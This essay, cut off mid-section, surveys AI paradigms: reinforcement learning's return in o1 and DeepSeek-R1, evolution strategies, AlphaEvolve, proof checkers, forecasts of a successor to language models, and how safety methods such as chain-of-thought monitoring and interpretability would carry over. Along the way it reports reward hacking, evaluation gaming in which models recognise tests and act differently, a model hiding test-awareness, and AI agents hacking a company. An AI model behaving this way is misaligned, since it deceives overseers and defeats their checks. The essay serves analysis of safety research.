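Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known argument for looking beyond reinforcement learning. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes him telling a conference in 2016 that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In unsupervised learning, a system predicts one part of its data from another part, so nobody has to label the data.

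He based this on how much a system can learn from each example. Slides by LeCun (2017) put the feedback in reinforcement learning at a few bits for some examples, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits per example in supervised learning and millions in unsupervised learning. He noted that those millions of bits are unreliable, and said the comparison was "not a jab at RL", since his laboratory worked on it.

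Language models largely followed this recipe, with text prediction as the cake. Silver and Sutton accept that reinforcement learning lost ground for a good reason. Its agents had mastered closed problems with one precise score but couldn't handle open-ended ones, whereas a model trained on human text could attempt almost anything. For several years the main use of reinforcement learning in leading models was RLHF.

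### The return inside language models

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought well. o1 solved 74% of the problems on a mathematics exam for strong American school students, compared with 12% for the earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem.

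OpenAI didn't publish the method. Four months later DeepSeek did, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, credit two of their team with showing that rewarding only the final outcome makes long chains of thought emerge. Their first version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no worked examples of how people reason. One training step goes roughly like this:

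1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. Suppose it writes eight.
2. A program gives each solution 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (R1-Zero was also rewarded for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format.)
3. The program compares each solution with the others by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
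4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights so that every token in the right solutions becomes more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. A limit stops any one step from changing the model too much.

Nobody grades the individual steps of reasoning, so training also reinforces mistakes in solutions that happen to reach the right answer. DeepSeek's developers considered grading each step. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that they gave up the idea because steps were hard to define and check, and because a model trained to grade them would invite reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

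If all eight solutions are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. A network that wrote random tokens would practically never solve an olympiad problem. This is probably a large part of why reinforcement learning couldn't be used on problems like these before pretraining.

DeepSeek's algorithm also replaces the learned estimate of future reward, which was central to Sutton's work, with the group's average score. So learning from reward came back without the temporal-difference method.

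In March 2025 Barto and Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In an editorial, *2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award*, Gams writes that reinforcement learning had moved from the periphery of AI to its centre, most visibly through its role in training language models. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sutton grants that language models use reinforcement learning as a set of tools, but says they still mimic people, have no goals of their own and stop learning once developers release them.

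### What reinforcement learning did to safety

The return of reinforcement learning also brought back models' tendency to exploit rewards. OpenAI noted "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its safety tests of o1. DeepSeek's developers trained R1-Zero with a program that checks answers because they had found that a model could exploit a learned judge during large-scale training. Such a program is harder to fool than a learned judge, but it can check only what someone has written a test for.

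Nobody has written such a test for good conduct. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), R1's final stage of training brought back learned judges to score helpfulness and safety, which the developers could do only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. The safety part of R1's training therefore relied on the kind of reward the developers had avoided when teaching it mathematics.

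Reasoning models also had safety benefits. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and o1 scored 0.84 on one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. The longer chains of thought also gave people something to monitor. OpenAI warned that this would work only if developers left the reasoning alone and didn't train it to look acceptable. DeepSeek did shape R1's reasoning to some extent, by rewarding the model for keeping to one language. That makes the reasoning easier to read, but it also shows that developers can't count on reasoning being readable by default.

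### Evolution strategies

Evolutionary methods were fashionable in the 1990s. They included genetic algorithms, which recombine parts of successful candidate solutions. Haigh says in Communications of the ACM that the biological vocabulary added excitement to what was essentially hill climbing, an old method of making small changes and keeping the improvements.

Researchers in reinforcement learning had the more specific objection that evolutionary methods ignore everything that happens during a game. When such a method is learning a game, it plays many times with one strategy and looks only at how often it wins. If the strategy wins, the method gives credit even to moves that were never played.

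In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a simple evolutionary method could roughly match reinforcement learning on simulated robots and video games. The method was also easy to run on many computers at once, because they had to exchange only scores. But the networks in this line of work had at most a few million weights, and most researchers doubted that the method would work for larger ones. According to a 2019 theoretical analysis, the difficulty of searching through weights grows with the square of their number, so going from a million weights to a billion makes the problem a million times harder.

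The method, called evolution strategies, is the one that Sarkar and colleagues later used to train a language model from scratch. It moves the weights towards the random noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

θ stands for all the weights, N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise in copy n, Rₙ is that copy's score and α sets the size of the step. The scores are first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Take a single weight and two copies, one with noise of +1 and the other with −1. If the first answers 60% of questions correctly and the second 40%, their rescaled scores are +1 and −1. The average of score times noise is then (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1))/2 = 1, so the weight goes up by α. With a billion weights, each copy's score reflects a billion random changes at once. It seemed obvious that finding the useful ones would take an enormous number of copies.

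Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found that 30 were enough to tune a language model. They say that earlier work used 10,000 or more copies of much smaller networks. (Sarkar and colleagues put the most that Salimans's team used at 1,440, but 30 is small by either count.) The task was to combine a set of numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950, because 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRPO, the one DeepSeek used. These were the accuracies for five of the seven models, where B means billions of weights:

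| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO, better of two settings | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Every method had the same number of attempts at training questions. If anything, the comparison favored reinforcement learning, because Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for all the evolutionary ones. The smallest model almost never found a right answer, so reinforcement learning had almost no right answers to reinforce, but some of its altered copies did better.

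This result comes from one arithmetic puzzle and models that are small by current standards. Sarkar and colleagues reported a more modest one, that their own version was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. In 2026, researchers have looked for tasks that suit evolution strategies better than reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) presents the method as a way to improve coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds.

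Qiu and colleagues also found less reward hacking with the evolutionary method than with GRPO. They rewarded a model with 7 billion weights only for how close its answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless training included a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Models trained with the evolutionary method didn't do this in any run, even without such a penalty. At about the same reward, the GRPO model had drifted roughly twice as far from the original.

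Their explanation is that reinforcement learning picks each token partly at random, so it has many chances to find a trick and then reinforce it. Evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly different models, so a trick has to keep working when the weights change a little. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet have direct evidence for this explanation. It is plausible for tricks as fragile as random symbols, but a capable model's plan to deceive its evaluators might keep working despite small weight changes, and nobody has tested that.

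### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps the language model fixed and evolves programs instead. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program the system produces.
2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
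3. A language model suggests changes to them.
4. The system compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best programs that work correctly go into the database, and the loop starts again.

If the system kept only the top-scoring programs, they would soon all be similar. It therefore maintains some variety, for instance by running several separate populations or by considering a program's length as well as its score.

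*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model's role as mutation. Older evolutionary programs made random changes, which usually break code. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so its changes are much more likely to run and to be worth trying. Mathematicians have used AlphaEvolve to find new constructions, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to data-centre scheduling and circuit design. The approach has also spread beyond Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

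People can read and test the resulting program before they use it, which helps with safety. But the loop favours whatever scores highly, including programs that exploit mistakes in the evaluator. Evolved designs can also be hard to understand. Irpan mentions a circuit designed by a genetic algorithm that needed one of its logic gates to work, even though that gate wasn't connected to anything.

### Expert systems

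In the 1980s most commercial AI was symbolic. Programmers interviewed experts and wrote down the experts' knowledge as rules, such as "if the engine turns over but does not start, check the fuel". Programs that applied such rules were called expert systems. As the market for expert systems collapsed, attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point in about 1999.

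The basic difficulty was that people know a great deal they never write down. Haigh illustrates this with two sentences: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To parse them correctly, a program has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Researchers never managed to write down enough of this background knowledge. A group at IBM used data instead, including 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in most research on language.

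In the 1990s, companies kept using rules to automate decisions under the name "business logic", and rules were central to network security. The technique had become ordinary software, and people stopped calling it AI.

### Proof checkers

Logical proof was the symbolic method that came back to the front of AI research. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, combined a language model with a symbolic program that deduces everything that follows from a geometrical figure. Olympiad problems often can't be solved without adding a new point or line. When the symbolic program got stuck, the language model added one, and the program ran again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems.

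AlphaProof covers more of mathematics and writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero, with accepted proofs taking the place of won games.

By 2026 AI systems were using proof checkers on research problems. A large team of AI agents produced OpenAI's proof of blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which has a computer-checked version. Much as in AlphaGeometry, a simple program checks what a neural network proposes.

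Of the three returns, that of symbolic methods has done the most for safety, because people can rely on a checked proof without knowing anything about the system that found it. A good checker is very hard to cheat, but it is easier to get the statement being proved wrong. For example, a checker would accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, since no such numbers exist. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem means what people think it means, and for claims about an AI system's safety, that brings back the problem of writing a specification.

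Symbolic methods came back without the interpretability they once had. People could read an expert system's rules and see why it had reached a conclusion. Today people can check AlphaProof's proofs, but the network that finds them is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

### Return by absorption

Most of these methods came back as parts of systems built around a pretrained network, which usually supplied something the old method had lacked. Reinforcement learning needed a model that sometimes succeeds, AlphaEvolve needed changes that don't break the program, and proof search needed good guesses about what to try next. Evolution strategies probably benefited too. Qiu and colleagues suggest that 30 copies may be enough because a pretrained model needs to change in relatively few ways to learn a new task, while Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch requires a very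 large population.

If this pattern holds, the next neglected method to return will probably be used within language models. Safety researchers could then study it in a system they already know how to run and test, which weakens the case for preparing for something wholly unfamiliar. They would still need to know how the method affects a model. Irpan and others had described reward hacking in games and robots years before o1, so anyone who expected reinforcement learning to return had a good idea of the problems it would bring.

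Three cases are not many, though, and neural networks are a counterexample. AlphaProof only partly fits the pattern, because it learned mostly from proofs it generated itself. All three cases are also being judged while language models dominate, and absorption could be a stage on the way to replacement. Developers are devoting a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, as one would expect early in such a change.

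The clearest test would be a system that reached the level of leading language models without pretraining on human data. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build one. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Ineffable is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data.

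## How likely another change of paradigm is, and how soon

Silver is betting that reinforcement learning, which came back as a part of language models, can now replace them. The past comebacks that make this sound plausible are a biased sample, because people write histories of the techniques that returned rather than the ones that didn't.

### Techniques that never regained the lead

Five approaches have led AI, or a large part of it, and then fallen behind: neural networks in the late 1960s, symbolic AI around 1990, and statistical speech models, support vector machines and networks of explicit probabilities from about 2009. Of these, only neural networks lead today.

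One in five is a very rough base rate. Splitting symbolic AI into separate techniques would lower it, and counting partial returns, such as proof checkers, would raise it. Some paradigms counted as not having returned could also still do so. Neural networks took more than forty years to get from *Perceptrons* to AlexNet, and support vector machines have had only about fourteen years to come back.

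The chance that a particular technique returns is also much lower than the chance that some technique does. Suppose ten neglected approaches each have an independent 3% chance of overtaking language models in the next decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A completely new method might succeed too. So a forecaster can think a change fairly likely while expecting each named candidate to fail, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prepare for one of them.

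### The hardware lottery

Base rates of past paradigm changes are less informative because the best idea does not always win. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and argued that the losing idea may be better in principle.

Suppose method A needs twice as much computation as method B for the same task, but today's chips run A's kind of computation ten times as fast. A will finish the task five times faster, and a laboratory that times both will probably drop B. Transformers have had this sort of advantage. During training, a transformer can process every token of a text at once, using the large matrix multiplications that graphics chips do best. Older recurrent networks had to process the text one token at a time, which left much of the chip idle.

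A successful method then gains a further advantage, because chip designers and programmers put their effort into whatever most customers run. Challengers can adapt their method to the hardware, as Sarkar and colleagues did when they rebuilt their evolutionary method around thin matrices, or choose a method that already suits it. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Silver's company will train its agents on a new generation of graphics chips, the same general kind of hardware that language models use.

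Hooker is now betting on a change herself. Fortune (2026) reported in February that her company, Adaption Labs, had raised $50 million to build models that use less computing power and adapt more easily to individual tasks.

The hardware lottery makes a change of paradigm less likely in the next few years, because a rival that runs inefficiently on existing chips is at a disadvantage whatever its merits. But for the same reason, a rival's poor results so far are weaker evidence against it than they seem. If chips changed, or if someone found a way to run the rival efficiently on existing ones, its position could improve quickly.

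### A forecast from age alone

In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander offered a simple way to estimate the probability of a paradigm change using Lindy's law. This is the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

Let a be the paradigm's current age and L its total lifetime, which is unknown. If there is nothing special about the present moment, the fraction of the lifetime that has already passed, a/L, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts more than another t years if L is greater than a + t, which means a/L is less than a/(a + t). The chance of that is a/(a + t), so the chance of replacement within t years is t/(a + t).

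Alexander starts the clock in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, so a is 9. The formula then gives a 10% chance of replacement within one year, 25% within three and 50% within nine. It also gives a 10% chance that the paradigm lasts more than another 81 years.

The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts. These are the results for the main dates in Alexander's history of AI:

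| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| RLHF and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| Long chains of thought, 2024 | 2 | 33% | 60% | 82% |

Part of this variation makes sense, because a change as large as deep learning should be rarer than one as large as the chain of thought. Alexander gives separate estimates for deep learning and the transformer. But someone could also reasonably date the current paradigm from 2024, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems changed how models acquire some of their most valuable abilities. With the same information as Alexander, that person would put the chance of replacement within a year at 33%, over three times his figure.

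The formula also measures the time until somebody invents a successor, since Alexander starts from the year of the transformer's invention. Hedging depends more on when the successor takes the lead. The transformer took five years to go from invention to ChatGPT. Alexander thinks the next paradigm would move faster, because most of those years went into building up computing power that laboratories now have. If it took only two years, somebody would have to invent the successor within one year for it to lead within three, which lowers the chance from 25% to 10%. But the successor may already exist in an obscure paper, as the transformer did in 2017.

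Alexander expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. He argues that even if the easy discoveries are gone, fields usually attract enough new researchers to make up for this, and AI has been adding them at an unprecedented rate. AI systems will soon do research too. But most of the new researchers work on language models rather than looking for alternatives, which makes his argument less convincing. DeepMind's safety researchers expect this concentration of effort to make the current paradigm harder to replace.

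### How long a successor has

A new paradigm matters most for safety if it arrives before language models become dangerous. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expected slower progress. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that month, he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

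These forecasts describe slightly different achievements, but they can serve as two deadlines. If we count from 2017, Lindy's law gives a successor about a 10% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 and about a 60% chance by 2040. Counting from 2024 raises these figures to about 33% and 88%. The deadline makes more difference than the starting date, so people who agree about how often paradigms change could still disagree about hedging because they expect powerful AI at different times.

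The deadline, however, depends on the paradigm. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If language models stopped improving, the forecast date would move later, and a new paradigm would have more time to arrive. The 10% figure is therefore most useful to someone who already expects language models to keep improving through 2027.

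A successor may not arrive until such a stall. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while more computing power still improves language models. If that stopped working, he expects they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, and progress would resume from roughly where it left off. He concludes that people should forecast AI progress by extrapolating from language models, even if something else eventually replaces them.

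That may be a good way to forecast capabilities, but it is a poor guide to alignment, because two equally capable systems could need quite different safety methods. The argument also applies only to laboratories with a successful product to protect. A new company has no reason to wait if its founders think language models are the wrong approach.

### The companies trying to replace language models

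Investors put more than two billion dollars into two such companies in the spring of 2026. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is the better funded. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round in European history, at a valuation of $5 billion. The British government also invested. Sovereign AI (2026), the government's fund for AI companies, says it is helping the start-ups it supports get visas and time on the country's largest AI supercomputers.

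By September, Silver had recruited four former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, which in 2019 could beat the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. Their record only partly supports the bet. AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaZero used no human games, but its programmers gave it the rules, and each game of Go ended in a clear result. Ineffable wants a system that learns everything from its own experience, from basic movement to scientific discovery, and that system may have neither the rules nor clear results to learn from.

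Yann LeCun has a different objection to language models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports a July talk in which he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which is building world models. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026) put the company's value before the investment at $3.5 billion.

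LeCun has often supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second to the brain. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. But video is very repetitive, so a byte of it usually contains much less new information than a byte of text. Children born blind also learn to reason with far less visual data. Text does leave out a huge amount of experience, but the calculation doesn't show that a system needs that experience to be intelligent.

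LeCun's approach has produced some results. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, choosing movements by predicting which would bring the arm closer to the goal shown in a picture. The tasks were simple, such as picking up an object and moving it.

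Richard Sutton's Oak Lab is the newest of the three companies and has the most radical aims. Sutton announced it in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the goal as a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

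Sutton and Javed think an agent has to keep learning because the world will always be far more complicated than the agent or any simulator. Whatever the agent knows is an approximation that it will need to revise as circumstances change. For the same reason, they consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

Sutton set out a design in a 2025 conference talk, *The Oak Architecture*. All parts of the agent would learn continually, and every weight would have its own learning rate, which the agent would also learn. The agent would invent its own abstractions in a repeating cycle. A household robot, for example, might go through these steps:

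1. It forms a new feature from what it already perceives, such as "the kettle is full".
2. It ranks this feature against others by how useful they seem.
3. It sets itself the task of making a highly ranked feature true.
4. It learns how to do so, and learns to predict what else will happen when it does.
5. It uses these predictions to plan, and builds further features on top of the ones it has.

Much of this is still a plan. According to galtay's notes on the design, Sutton thought some steps would be done if researchers could solve continual deep learning, but for one category of steps he had many ideas and "no specific proposal".

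Sutton does have a result on one of the obstacles. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they face a long series of new tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random weights, and networks trained this way went on learning. Sutton now says the same ideas can cure catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. That is a different problem, because a network that stays able to learn could still forget.

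None of these results comes close to a general-purpose rival to language models. To matter on the AI Futures Project's timetable, a successor from one of these companies would have to go from robot arms or small networks to the level of today's leading models within about a year. Lindy's 10% for 2027 therefore looks too high. The lack of a rival so far is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, since AlexNet appeared only three years after neural networks first matched Microsoft's speech system.

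### What the challengers have said about safety

The three founders have published more about how their systems would learn than about how to control them. AMI's launch announcement, quoted in The Express Tribune, described systems that would be "controllable and safe". In a later passage quoted by the Singapore Economic Development Board, the company said its systems would plan their actions under real-world constraints "with an emphasis on safety and reliability". A system that predicts the consequences of its actions could reject plans it predicts would cause harm, but someone would still have to define harm, and the predictions would have to be right.

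Sovereign AI's announcement of the investment in Ineffable describes no safety measures. Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay is still the fullest public account of how they would make such agents safe. In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes complains that they treat alignment as a straightforward problem they already know how to solve in outline. He had earlier made the same complaint about LeCun's design for autonomous AI.

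Oak's cycle of self-made tasks would also make the agent harder to supervise. People would choose its overall reward, but it would set its own intermediate goals in terms of features it had invented. A supervisor would need to understand those features to know what the agent was trying to do.

### Whether language models have a ceiling

All three founders think language models will stop short of full intelligence. Sutton's version of this claim is the most specific. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarises his view that language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will be enough, and that an architecture that can learn this way will make them obsolete. Sutton has also said that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, but he gives no way to measure the rest.

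*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. For example, the model can keep notes and consult them the next day. A person with severe amnesia can do a lot with a notebook, but would struggle to learn the violin from one. It is unclear whether a demanding job is more like the tasks a notebook can support or more like learning the violin.

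The ARC-AGI-3 test gives some evidence. It puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. These scores show that language models can work out new rules within a session. The test doesn't measure whether they can accumulate skills over months, an ability Sutton says they lack.

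Paid work comes closer to that. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Performance could still level off somewhere above that, because progress can look the same whether or not it is about to slow. But nobody could have predicted from the 2025 results where it would level off.

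The research group Epoch AI found clearer signs of weakness when it tested six recent models that month on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% when graded against that standard. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. Someone who believes in a ceiling would expect faults like these, but they are also common in junior researchers, who usually get better.

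LeCun's claim is about the physical world. In an article published by ABC News in June 2026, Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. By November, language models could do something similar in simulation. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them control of a simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. A real body is harder to control than a simulated one, but training mostly on text hasn't kept language models out of robotics altogether.

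### What the Riemann hypothesis shows

The strongest evidence against claims that language models will hit a ceiling comes from mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes had used the hypothesis the year before as an example of how a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. That point still holds, because the problem had been open since 1859.

The proof rules out one simple kind of ceiling. If language models could only repeat or rearrange what people had already worked out, they would have been little help with a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. The implications for other work are less clear. A program can check a formal proof in minutes, so developers can train models on millions of attempts and run thousands of agents at once on a single problem. Someone who starts a company may wait years to learn whether the plan was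 good, and won't be able to tell which decision was responsible. Success in mathematics shows how far these systems can go with quick and reliable feedback, so the remaining case for a ceiling is mostly about work that lacks it.

The result also partly supports Sutton and Silver, who had predicted that AI would go beyond human knowledge by learning from its own attempts. The models that do well in mathematics have had a lot of this practice. But they started from human text, which Silver now proposes to leave out, so their success, though good evidence for reinforcement learning, is poor evidence that it would work better without that text.

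Such results make it less likely that language models will stall and developers will need a successor, but more likely that somebody will find one. Byrnes believes there is a simple learning algorithm that people have failed to discover, and AI can now solve some problems that people have failed to solve for much longer. Finding a learning algorithm may suit AI particularly well, because a program can score each candidate by how quickly it learns, much as AlphaEvolve scores the programs it evolves. But small experiments may not reveal which candidates will keep improving at scale, as Papert's mistake about neural networks showed. Language models could discover their own successor if they can overcome this difficulty.

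## How much of today's safety research depends on transformers and human feedback

Very little current safety research would stop working just because the successor to today's language models was not a transformer. Much more depends on models learning from human text and no longer learning by the time developers release them. A successor could change either of these and still be a neural network.

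A system built on a different paradigm might have a new component inside the network, learn mainly from its own experience, or use a new learning algorithm. The main safety methods rely on different properties of a system, so each of these changes would undermine some methods but not others.

### Behavioural evaluations

In a behavioural evaluation, testers give a system a task and record what it does. For example, they might leave a password where it would make the task easier and see whether the system uses it. Testers only have to control the system's situation and observe its actions, so the method works whatever is inside the system. The software that runs the tests and searches the records would carry over to other paradigms too. A system that had never learned a language couldn't answer written questions, but testers could still watch it act in a simulation.

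It is less certain that the results would mean the same thing. Testers assume that a system behaves in use as it did in the test, which is already doubtful for language models. A model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, which *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation gaming and describes as a growing threat to the validity of alignment audits. The paper draws on interviews with 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

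Testers also assume that the system they tested is the one people will use. If a system kept learning and changed significantly every week, a set of tests that took a month to run would always be out of date. A new learning algorithm wouldn't necessarily involve continual learning, but the successors that Byrnes and Sutton expect would both have it.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Reading a model's written reasoning is the most fragile of the main methods. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for it to work:

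1. The model has to write out its reasoning to do complex tasks.
2. The writing is in language that people can read.
3. It reflects the computation that actually produced the answer.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour that shows up in the writing.
5. The monitor catches more than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

When all five hold, the method is very useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

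Replacing attention layers with recurrent ones doesn't directly threaten any of these conditions, because the model still writes one token at a time. A component that let the network do much more work before each token would threaten the first. An agent that learned only from experience, without human text, would probably fail the second. A new learning algorithm might not threaten any of them. For example, a model trained on human text with Sarkar and colleagues' evolutionary method could still learn to write out its reasoning.

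### Interpretability

The simplest interpretability tool is a probe, a small formula that reads one property from a network's internal activity, such as whether the network represents a statement as true. A probe can detect only what researchers have trained it to detect. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have started to use probes in some products.

Sparse autoencoders are a way to find concepts that nobody has specified in advance. A network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to separate them. It converts the activity x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list. Training minimises

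‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets the penalty for using features.

Suppose a network has two units and represents "dog" by the pattern (1, 0), "Paris" by (−0.5, 0.87) and "anger" by (−0.5, −0.87). Activity of (−1, 1.74) could mean Paris at strength 2, or Paris at strength 3 with dog and anger at strength 1 each, because equal amounts of the three patterns cancel out. The total strength is 2 in the first explanation and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first.

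This procedure doesn't require attention layers or human text, but it does require that concepts form simple patterns and that only a few are active at once. The second requirement should hold for any general-purpose system, because such a system contains far more knowledge than it needs at any given moment. But researchers usually name a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it. For an agent that learned from cameras and sensors, they would have to look at situations instead, and some of its concepts might have no human name. The experts whom Taylor and colleagues consulted already disagree about how many such concepts language models have and how much they matter.

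A tool can also still apply after a change of paradigm without being very useful. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, DeepMind's interpretability researchers dropped fully reverse-engineering networks as their main aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measure its progress by experiment.

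One of the newer tools depends much more heavily on language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activity match the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

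The method works because the copies can already write English. To use it on an agent without language, researchers would need a separate language model to translate. This might work if the agent's concepts resembled the language model's, and Wentworth's work on natural latents suggests they sometimes would.

### RLHF and training on written principles

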